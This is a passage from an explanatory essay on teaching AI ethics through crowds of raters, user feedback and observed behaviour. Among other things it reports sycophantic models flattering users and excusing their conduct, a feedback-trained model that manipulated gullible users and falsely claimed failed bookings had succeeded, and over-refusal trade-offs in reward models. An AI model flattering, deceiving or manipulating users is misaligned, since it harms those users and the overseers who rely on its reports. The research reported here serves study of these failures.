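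Groups overlap, which makes this difficult. A user can be a woman, a Catholic and over sixty, and ten such yes-or-no categories make 1,024 possible combinations, most of which would have almost no raters. Brodkey and colleagues avoid splitting the data by combination. Their algorithm keeps a running recommendation for each group, combines the recommendations for the groups a rater belongs to, and updates them from that rater's single comparison. They prove that it eventually matches the best possible distortion in every group at once. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the policy is free to give, that group's distortion approaches 1.

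The amount of data the algorithm needs depends heavily on the size of the smallest group and barely on the number of groups. Developers need fifty times as many raters to learn as much about a group that makes up 1 per cent of users as about one that makes up half. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the algorithm's distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

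Coffee is an easy case, though, because each person can have the kind they like. The woman's question about her sister also concerns the sister and the husband, neither of whom rated anything. Much of what people want from an AGI would also involve acting in a world they share. If it managed a city's water supply in a drought, it could explain its decision differently to each resident, but it would have to make one decision for the whole city.

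The most extreme option is to train a separate model for every user. This requires many ratings from each person and risks teaching the system to flatter. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that such personalization is a different goal from pluralism, since predicting what one user likes doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population.

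They also describe three kinds of pluralism. Suppose someone asks a system whether a city should have more car-free streets. A system with Overton pluralism would set out the main positions that people hold. One with steerable pluralism would argue faithfully from whatever viewpoint the user asked for, such as that of people with limited mobility. One with distributional pluralism would give each answer as often as people do, so if half of them want many more car-free streets, half of its answers would favor that.

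A system can match the overall proportions and still be wrong about every group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other favour a plan. A system that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50 per cent support overall. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated both a kind of pluralism and a human population to measure it against. None tested whether a system covers the range of positions within a particular country or subgroup.

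Setting out the range of views is appealing for ethical learning because it keeps the disagreements that a single score discards. It works best when the system is advising someone who will make the decision. When the system itself has to act, it needs a rule for choosing, so it again faces the problems of the Borda count and its alternatives.

### Who has done the rating

The results of any method depend on the raters, and until recently there were few of them. The Anthropic data that Siththaranjan and colleagues used came from 115 people, all working in English. Two later datasets are much broader. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), describes PRISM, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, describes Community Alignment.

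| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |

The participants in PRISM, who were born in 75 countries, first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. Kirk and colleagues then asked them to choose subjects for two ordinary conversations with models, two about something they valued, and two about something people in their community would argue over. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to the participant's profile, so researchers can see who liked which answers, which they couldn't see in anonymous pooled data.

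People with different backgrounds often raised the same subjects but disagreed about the answers. The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven among those in Africa. With only 100 raters, chance alone changed the order of the top ten considerably.

Kirk and colleagues then ran a simulation that bears on whether many teachers are better than a few. They drew a small group from their American or British sample, let it choose the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that served the population badly. All-male groups tended to choose worse models for people who weren't men. In the American sample, groups of 100 white people chose slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative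 groups did, but worse ones for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45 per cent of the time when participants saw it beside up to three others.

These results support having more raters and more varied ones, but they come from choosing between finished models, not from training a new one. PRISM's participants were all English speakers on a crowdwork site, and the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. The ratings also aren't purely moral judgements. Participants gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that ended with a question, and lower scores to refusals. When asked beforehand what mattered in a model, nearly everyone wanted it to be factual and helpful, but they disagreed widely on whether sharing their values mattered.

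### What changes when the raters change

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on the ratings of different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. On average, three people rated each answer. For any given quality, raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the answers.

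Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. A model trained on "the conservative view" or "the female view" therefore still averages over people who disagree.

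The researchers trained separate versions of seven small and medium-sized models on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. On emotional awareness, versions trained on liberal raters improved by 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on conservative raters, and versions trained on white raters improved by 4.7 points more than those trained on Black raters. On toxicity, versions trained on female raters improved by 3.4 points more than those trained on male raters. So the identity of the raters has a modest effect on what a model learns. It is less clear that the higher-scoring versions are better, because any standard for measuring toxicity or emotional awareness has to favour some raters' judgments over others'.

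When Ali and colleagues kept every rating, toxicity fell about 53 per cent more than when they replaced the ratings of each answer with a majority vote. A five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22 per cent more than a yes-or-no scale. They conclude that these technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of raters, but the effects are hard to compare because one set of figures is in percentage points and the other is relative. Keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many labels to learn from, which may explain part of the gain. Still, a developer who recruits a diverse crowd and then takes a majority vote may lose much of the range of views that the crowd was recruited to provide.

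### Does this training narrow what a model says?

For mathematical reasons, RLHF might suppress answers that only a minority of raters prefer. In its standard form, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(u/λ), where u is the answer's reward, learned from the ratings, and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give two answers, and raters prefer the first by 60 to 40. If λ is 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60 per cent of the time, the same as the raters' split. If λ is 0.1, that rises to 98 per cent. As λ approaches zero, the probability of the minority's answer does too.

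The best evidence on what released models do comes from the study behind Community Alignment, in which Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as travel advice or help with writing. The researchers had selected some answers to lean towards either religious and traditional values or secular and rational ones, and others to lean towards either economic and physical security or individual self-expression. In all five countries, people's preferences varied widely around the midpoint between these opposing values.

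The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and they covered the positions of only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. The answers leaned less that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security values. Making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably widen the range of values in their answers.

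A language model judged which way the answers leaned, and it agreed with the researchers' labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time. Its errors probably don't explain such a lopsided result. The study shows that these models are narrower than the public, but not that ratings made them so, because released models have been through several kinds of training, on text that leans towards some cultures. To isolate the effect of ratings, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after rating-based training, with everything else unchanged.

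The narrowness limits what a system can learn from raters, even if ratings didn't cause it, because raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, but if none of the candidate answers mentions faith, the system can't learn this from the ratings, however many religious people take part. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained nothing on the traditional side, or nothing on the security side.

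They tested how much this limits learning, using PRISM's prompts and the judge model in place of human raters. The judge always chose the answer closer to one value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. With ordinary candidate answers, the trained models beat the originals on that value barely more often than chance. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers representing "diverse values". Models trained on choices among these answers won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. This suggests that the model could already express the missing views but did not do so by default.

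Community Alignment uses this way of generating answers. Its raters chose among four answers at a time and explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons, so a system can learn from their reasons as well as their choices. At least ten people rated answers to each of about 2,500 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, which gives some idea of what careful teaching on a large scale would cost.

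The method can only bring out views the model has already absorbed. If a group's way of life barely appears in the training text, a developer would have to let raters from that group write the answers they wanted to see, which takes longer than choosing from given answers and is closer to a conversation.

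## Can it learn from everyday conversation with its users?

The woman who asked a chatbot about her sister's husband would probably have replied to its advice. If it told her to speak to her sister, she might have answered that her sister is eight months pregnant and has asked the family for a few quiet weeks. That reply includes the fact that makes the advice worse, whereas a rater who marked the advice down would have recorded only that another answer was better. She would also have written it without being hired to.

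Much of the research on such replies uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the users' messages. About 27 per cent opened a conversation and 40 per cent made a new request. Another 27 per cent tried the same request again with feedback, 5 per cent repeated it without any, and 1 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction.

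Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) counted feedback more strictly in *WildReward*. In their sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17 per cent were negative about the previous answer, 1 per cent were positive, and 82 per cent expressed no clear opinion. Excluding opening messages, Jin and colleagues' figure for feedback is 36 per cent, about twice as high, partly because they also count questions that take the subject further. The published examples are about things like the length of an essay or more creative themes for a summer camp. Neither team counted how many of the complaints were moral, but probably only a small share were.

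### From a complaint to a lesson

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their method Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. When a user's follow-up contains feedback, the model rewrites its earlier answer using that feedback. It is instructed to follow safety and ethical guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. The two answers form a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as better, and direct preference optimisation trains the model to favour the rewrite.

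Many requests get no useful reply from the user, so the method relies on the user's past messages. A language model reads them and lists up to five points about how the person likes the assistant to respond, which the researchers call a persona. The model then writes 64 answers to the request, a reward model scores them given the persona, and the best and worst answers become the preference pair. If someone's history suggests they like statistics, answers with statistics will tend to score higher. The training example also includes the persona, so the model learns to give statistics to people who like them, not to everyone.

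In the sister's case, the rewritten answer might advise waiting until after the birth. From this pair, the model could learn to ask about people's circumstances before advising them, to keep bad news from pregnant women, or to back down when a user objects. The pair fits all three lessons, so the model needs other examples to tell which is right. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as the central problem of learning from users. One message may call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for any lasting change.

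Jin and colleagues tested their method on a small Llama model. OpenAI's o3 model compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's persona into account. The Llama model won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons before training and 52 per cent after training on rewrites. Ten human judges, who each looked at 50 exchanges, preferred the trained versions to the original Llama model about 73 per cent of the time.

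The researchers also ran the most direct test so far of whether learning from many users is better than learning from a few. They drew one training set from 1,268 users, who contributed a few exchanges each, and another of similar size from only 10 users. The model trained on the larger group won more comparisons and improved more as the amount of data grew. Similarly, Peng and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and found that the models trained on more users were consistently better at recognising the better of two answers.

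The correlation formula predicts this, since ten people who write many messages will keep repeating their own quirks. But the result is narrower than Goertzel and Pitt's claim. Jin and colleagues removed all non-English requests, so they varied the number of people much more than the range of cultures. Their ten users were also ordinary members of the public who happened to write a lot. A small team of careful developers, the real alternative to a crowd, might have done better. Comparing 10 users with 1,268 also can't show whether 100 would have been enough.

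The benefit also depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that an existing reward model scored below the original, along with pairs that showed signs of a poor or ambiguous request. With this filter, training on rewrites improved the model by 23.4 points in the comparisons based on real users and by 17.7 points on standard tests. Without it, the gains were 2.5 and 3.3 points. Users' messages included harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted their earlier requests.

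So most of what the model gained from the crowd depended on a second model, built beforehand, that filtered the lessons. This may not matter much for questions of style, but on moral questions a filter that reflects common opinion would tend to discard complaints that few people had thought of before. Such complaints are a large part of the reason for wanting varied teachers.

These tests measured how well answers suited a particular user and how well they followed instructions, mostly with another model as judge. None of them tested ethics. The method also raised average accuracy on mathematics and science tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, after simulated users had pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong without correcting it. This is mildly encouraging, because people can often tell that a remark was unkind without knowing what would have been better. But a moral problem,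 unlike a mathematical one, may not have a right answer to find.

There is some evidence that casual conversation reveals what people value. In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, averaging about 159 exchanges each. A model then predicted their answers to a standard questionnaire on values. Its predictions matched the participants' own answers moderately well, but it overestimated how much they cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. Zhang and colleagues found a lean in the same direction in released models. If this error is common, a system could talk with traditional people and still judge their values to be closer to its own default than they are.

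### Learning that continues after release

Jin and colleagues used a fixed set of old conversations for training. They expected that a model would improve much more if it kept learning from its own users, and researchers have since made some progress towards such a model.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with rewrites and reward models. After the user's next message arrives, the model goes back over its own answer and works out how likely it would have been to write each word if it had seen that message first. The lesson for each word is

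A = log [P(word, given the conversation and the next message) / P(word, given the conversation alone)]

Suppose the model begins a draft email with "Hey", and the user asks for something more formal. If the request lowers the probability of "Hey" from 20 to 5 per cent, A is about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely in similar drafts. If the user instead asks for the answer to a sum, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing.

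The researchers first trained models on old conversations. One model's score on a standard test of helpfulness rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent after training on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. It rose to only 50.7 per cent after training on 14,000 conversations chosen at random, and performance on difficult mathematics and coding requests fell slightly. The researchers then let models learn continuously from simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, the model beat its original version more than 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behaviour too.

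That flexibility is useful for tone, but if users can make a system dishonest as easily as they can make it informal, it has not learned to be honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell well-meant signals from adversarial ones, and that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time. They suggest giving the model principles for interpreting feedback, but someone would still have to write those principles.

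These experiments were fairly short. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models for up to a year. Each model did tasks for simulated users by day and trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. In most experiments, the task was to buy the right product from an online shop, scored from 0 to 100. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", mainly to compare judges.

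When the model was judged by the shop's own record of whether the purchase matched the request, its score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week. In the one life that continued for a year with this judge, the score never fell below 55 after the early improvement. Learning every night is therefore not harmful in itself. But when the model judged its own work with help from the user's comments, its average score peaked at about 52 on the sixth day, was back where it started after two weeks, and ended the year at 5.

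Kongsilp then added a separate small model that read only the user's request and reaction. This reader stayed fixed throughout each life. One version scored politeness as approval. It gave full marks to an attempt that got a simulated customer nothing, after the customer, who had wanted a pair of loafers, ended with "thank you so much for trying to help me!" Five models used this version, and three of them collapsed after the first night, each having learned from one to three such failures.

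A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and taught the model nothing if not. For two weeks, four of its five models did nearly as well as those with the shop's record. The four models' scores then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although few of their lessons were wrong. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether that is why their scores fell.

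The most worrying result comes from a customer service test in which customers could not see whether the model had really changed a booking. They sincerely thanked it for work it had not done. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted as lessons were failures. The share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23 per cent to 4 per cent.

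People who ask for moral advice are often in the same position as those customers. The woman can say whether the advice felt right to her, but she may never learn how it affected her sister, who isn't in the conversation. Even a system that read its users' reactions perfectly couldn't learn from them about harm the users don't see.

Kongsilp's models were tiny and their users were simulated. In the shop, the models mostly learned to finish a purchase. A much more capable system might judge its own work better and forget less, but the customer's ignorance doesn't depend on the size of the model.

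### When users reward flattery

Even users who know all the facts may reward the wrong answer because it is pleasant. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company normally trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

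Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automatic tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model despite the testers' unease because the test results and user reactions were favourable.

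The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

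This is OpenAI's own account, which it called an early assessment, and it can't show how much of the trouble came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The failure of the user test is more instructive. The test measured whether people liked the model, which is roughly what the new reward signal measured too, so a model that had learned to be liked was bound to pass. Testing on more users would only have made that result more certain, because the users shared an error, in the terms of the correlation formula.

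Experiments suggest that the error is common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not at fault 51 per cent of the time, on average. The Decoder describes a milder case from the research, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that people are supposed to take it home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

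Cheng and colleagues then asked 804 people to imagine themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply, and another 800 to discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. In each group, some people got a flattering model and others a franker one. People rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again, even though its answers left them less inclined to make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a larger version of the research in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

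Even a difference of 9 per cent can matter, because RLHF with a weak penalty for drifting magnifies small preferences. If users preferred flattering answers to frank ones by 55 to 45, a model that began by giving each equally often would end up flattering 88 per cent of the time (again with λ = 0.1).

The forum's verdicts probably reflect American norms, and strangers who have heard only one side of a quarrel can be wrong about it. But unlike the person who wrote the post, they had nothing to gain from hearing that the writer was right. When a system learns from users' reactions to advice about their own behaviour, its teachers have the same conflict of interest as the writer. Paid annotators reading about someone else's problem mostly don't, which is one way ratings are better than conversation.

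### A crowd does not protect its weakest members

One experiment gives a reason to doubt that sensible users would outvote the others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told the model about temptations such as drugs or violence. The researchers made some users gullible, and these users gave high ratings to answers that encouraged them, while the rest gave high ratings to sound advice.

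Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from information about their character and encouraged their worst impulses, while still giving everyone else good advice. The averaging argument for having many teachers depends on everybody's judgements being combined into one answer. If a model can tell its users apart, it can learn different behaviour for each kind, and then feedback from the careful 98 per cent doesn't correct what it learns from the gullible 2 per cent.

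When 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model scored the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests missed the harmful behaviour. Ordinary safety training did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In a different setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip.

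The researchers simulated these users and designed them to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. They also point out that a model usually has no information about its paid annotators, which makes them hard to target individually. A user's persona gives a model this information. Yun and colleagues worry about a similar risk they call "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot that understands someone's values could use them to mislead that person.

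### Users who teach the wrong lesson on purpose

Some people will try to make the system worse. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with the public on Twitter, and withdrew it within about a day because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of the worst posts only repeated what a user had told Tay to say, so the episode is weaker evidence about learning than people often assume. But it shows that developers of any system open to everyone should expect organised mischief from the first day.

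A developer can reduce the damage by combining ratings in a way that extreme values barely affect. Suppose people rate a kind of answer from 1 to 10. The honest raters all give it 3, and 50 others agree to give it 10.

| | Honest ratings of 3 | Coordinated ratings of 10 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common topic | 950 | 50 | 3.35 | 3 |
| Rare topic | 40 | 50 | 6.9 | 10 |

The median is the middle rating when all of them are in order. On the common topic, the campaign doesn't move it. If the honest ratings were more spread out, it would move a little, to the rating that about 53 per cent of honest raters are at or below. On the rare topic, the same 50 people are a majority, so they set the median, and it does worse than the mean. No rule that uses only the ratings can fix this, because it can't distinguish 50 liars and 40 honest people from 50 honest people and 40 liars.

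A system that deals with the whole public may have millions of users but still get few ratings on any one question. Moral questions about small communities, unusual illnesses or little-known customs are likely to get few. A developer could limit how much each account counts, look for groups that rate suspiciously alike, and wait for more ratings on rare topics before training on them. All of these have drawbacks, because a small community with a real grievance may also rate alike, and waiting for more people to confirm its complaint could mean never acting on it. Even on the common topic, the median would not reflect the ratings of 50 honest people who were the only ones affected by the answer.

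Everyday conversation makes the statistics even harder, because each answer usually gets only one reaction, from the person who asked, whereas a thousand people may rate one answer in a survey. The developer has to decide which conversations are similar enough to count as the same question before it can take a median of the reactions, and this decision also determines which topics are rare.

A small number of bad lessons can matter even without a campaign. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. In their training set of about 186,000 reactions, they found 572 such complaints, roughly 0.3 per cent, and corrected the labels. The resulting reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent without the correction.

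The correction also made the reward model worse at handling harmless requests. It preferred a helpful answer to a needless refusal 72 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the uncorrected model. A few hundred labels therefore determined how the model treated a whole class of requests, and the researchers chose those labels with the help of another language model.

### What the channel would need

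To learn ethics, the system needs evidence about its advice from someone other than the person who received it. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user can check the result, and adding verified outcomes wherever they exist. No database can verify moral advice. The nearest substitutes are the people the advice affected, such as the sister, and outsiders who read the conversation with the user's consent. Getting their feedback is slower and more expensive than collecting a thumbs-up, and there would be far fewer of them than users.

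Users' later reactions would help too. Someone who enjoyed hearing that a quarrel was all the other person's fault may see it differently a month later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That is an improvement only if the company measures satisfaction by something other than whether people come back, because Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people more willing to do so.

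The system should also ask questions, as Goertzel and Pitt wanted. The training methods described here leave little room for this, since they use whatever users happen to say. When a user objects to a piece of advice, the system could often find out with one question whether the advice was wrong or only unwelcome, and whether the objection applies to other people. The answer would indicate when the lesson applies, which a preference pair does not. Asking would be less useful with people who are deceiving themselves or trying to deceive the system.

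Finally, lessons should take effect slowly enough for someone to check them. Kongsilp's models could be ruined in a single night, and OpenAI needed about two days to recognise a problem that its tests had missed. It could then undo the update because it still had the earlier version. A system that learned continuously from the public would need saved copies of its earlier versions, tests that don't depend on its users' approval, and people with the authority to restore an earlier copy. Restoring a chatbot undoes most of what went wrong with it, except what it has already said to people. But an AGI might have acted on a bad lesson in the meantime, and restoring an earlier copy would not reverse those actions.

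## Can it learn from watching how people treat one another?

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel give their own account of it, usually one that favors themselves. A system that watched the quarrel would see what each person did and how the others reacted. It could also learn from people who would never deliberately teach it.

### Norms that nobody can state

People know a good deal about behaving well that they can't put into words. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) calls this knowledge implicit norms. One example is how close to stand to someone during a conversation. People agree when somebody stands too close, but nobody can state the rule precisely. A rater shown a breach of such a norm could mark it, but the people who write the questions may never think to include one.

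Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the word "sanction" for anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. In their theory, a behaviour is a norm when people across a community habitually approve of it, or disapprove of its opposite. So a system can learn people's habits by watching what they do, but it must also watch the sanctions to learn which habits are norms. Most people in an office may drink coffee in the morning and greet the cleaner, but only someone who skips the greeting gets a disapproving look.

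Norms of this kind govern dealings between strangers. Among friends and family, what is appropriate depends on their history together. Friends may take turns paying for dinner, and a system that saw only one dinner might conclude that one was taking advantage of the other.

### Whose conduct to copy

Goertzel and Pitt wanted their game character to learn ethics partly by watching its teacher interact with other players. They count "ethical habit" among the kinds of ethical knowledge a mature mind needs. People acquire it through imitation and reinforcement, often without understanding the reasons behind it. They also wanted OpenCog to notice changes in the feelings of people it knew and apply what it learned to strangers.

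The records from Orkin and Roy's online game, the Restaurant Game, are an example of the data a program could learn from. A program with enough of these records could learn that customers usually pay before they leave. To learn that they ought to pay, it would need records of customers who left without paying and of how the staff responded. Players may not respond as real staff would, because they lose nothing when a bill in the game goes unpaid.

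The plan to weight teachers by social acceptance makes some sense, because people tend to avoid anyone who has cheated them. But the plan works only if people can find out that they were cheated and are free to go elsewhere. In Kongsilp's experiment, customers thanked the model for changing their bookings when it had not, and they had no way to find out.

Acceptance also depends on the norms of the group. Leibo and colleagues point out that approval and disapproval can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. In a town that shuns anyone who marries outside their religion, those who shun are well accepted and those who object may not be, so a system that weighted its teachers by acceptance would learn mostly from the shunners. It would also discount anyone whom others avoided out of prejudice. The second measure that Goertzel and Pitt suggest, how often people help the AGI towards its goals,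 favours teachers who let the system have its way.

Goertzel and Pitt offer no evidence on how often acceptance and good conduct occur together. A better sign might be how a person treats people who can do nothing for them in return. A system could observe this in a shared world.

### Working back from choices to values

Copying people gives a system no guidance in a situation where it has never seen anyone act. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to solve this by inferring what people value from how they behave. It looks for a reward that would explain their behaviour, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given and the system looks for behaviour that scores well.

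Suppose that in each round of a game, a player can give up 1 point so that her partner gains g points. The learner assumes that she values each of her partner's points at w times one of her own, so giving is worth wg − 1 to her. It also assumes that she usually picks the better option but sometimes slips:

P(give) = 1/(1 + exp(−4(wg − 1)))

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, and the 4 represents how consistent she is. The learner tries a value of w, works out how a player with that value would behave, compares this with what she did, and adjusts w to reduce the difference.

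| Partner's gain | How often she gives | Prediction if w = 0.1 | If w = 0.4 | If w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 30% | 4% | 31% | 83% |
| 3 | 70% | 6% | 69% | 99% |
| 4 | 90% | 8% | 92% | almost 100% |

A weight of 0.4 fits well, so the learner can predict how she would respond to offers it has never seen. For instance, it would expect her to give up 2 points if her partner gained 10, because those 10 points are worth 4 to her.

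The learner needs to see a variety of offers. If her partner always gained 3 points and she gave 70 per cent of the time, her choices would fit a weight of 0.4. They would fit a weight of about 0.6 equally well if she were a more erratic player, with 1 in place of the 4.

### Learning to share onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method to learn from two cultural groups. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play an online cooking game in 60-second rounds. Each participant made onion soup beside another chef, who had to walk much further to fetch onions. Participants could leave onions for the other chef on a counter between the two kitchens, but this left less time to make their own soup. Participants didn't know that the other chef was a computer program, which called for help whenever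 it passed the counter empty-handed.

In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. The researchers trained a separate agent on each group's play. On a scale where an agent having onions itself counts as 1, the other chef having an onion counted as 0.08 for the agent trained on White participants and 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino participants. The agent trained on Latino participants also placed more value on sharing in six new kitchen layouts.

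The researchers then gave both agents a new task. Each agent had some money and unpredictable expenses, and at every step it could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often. Both tended to donate more when they had plenty and the poorer agent had run out.

This shows that a learned weight can carry over to a new task, but the researchers did the hardest part for the agents by telling them that onions in the pot corresponded to money in hand and adding a penalty for running out. They didn't give the donation task to people, so we don't know whether the Latino participants would have donated more than the White ones. Oliveira and colleagues themselves mention a study in which Maasai men played an economic game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

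The difference between the groups is also fairly weak evidence about culture. It was statistically significant only in the first round. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants but 52 per cent of the Latino ones, and gender seemed to affect sharing too. Nobody lost money by helping. The typical spread within each group was more than twice the gap between the groups' averages, so an agent that judged people by their group's average would often be wrong about them.

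### Several values at once

People often weigh several values against one another, which makes their choices harder to interpret. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who cares twice as much about time as about fuel, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so she takes the highway even though it is slower. An observer might wrongly conclude that she cares more about fuel than time.

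In their method, the learner first works out what each value means in a particular setting from comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much weight each agent gives to each value.

They tested this on simulated firefighters and drivers. The firefighters balanced professional caution against saving as many lives as possible, while the drivers, on part of Shanghai's road network, balanced sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned values correctly predicted which of two courses of action an agent would prefer more than 99 per cent of the time for the firefighters and at least 95 per cent for the drivers.

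But the learner sometimes got the drivers' reasons wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, and the learner inferred weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still reproduced the driver's routes, because roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel. The mistake would matter if a new road saved fuel but took longer, because the learner might choose it for a driver who cared nothing about fuel.

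These agents were also unusually easy to learn from, because they acted rationally on their values and the researchers gave the learner each agent's complete decision rule instead of a sample of its behaviour. The researchers also assumed that everyone understands each value the same way, which they accept may be untrue in a multicultural society.

### A value or a mistake?

People are less rational than those simulated drivers, so a learner has to decide which of their actions reflect their values and which are mistakes. The cooking game shows how hard this can be. In the second round, participants changed places with the other chef, who helped half of them. In the third round, those who had been helped shared at least twice as many onions per soup as they had in the first, while the rest shared about as many as before.

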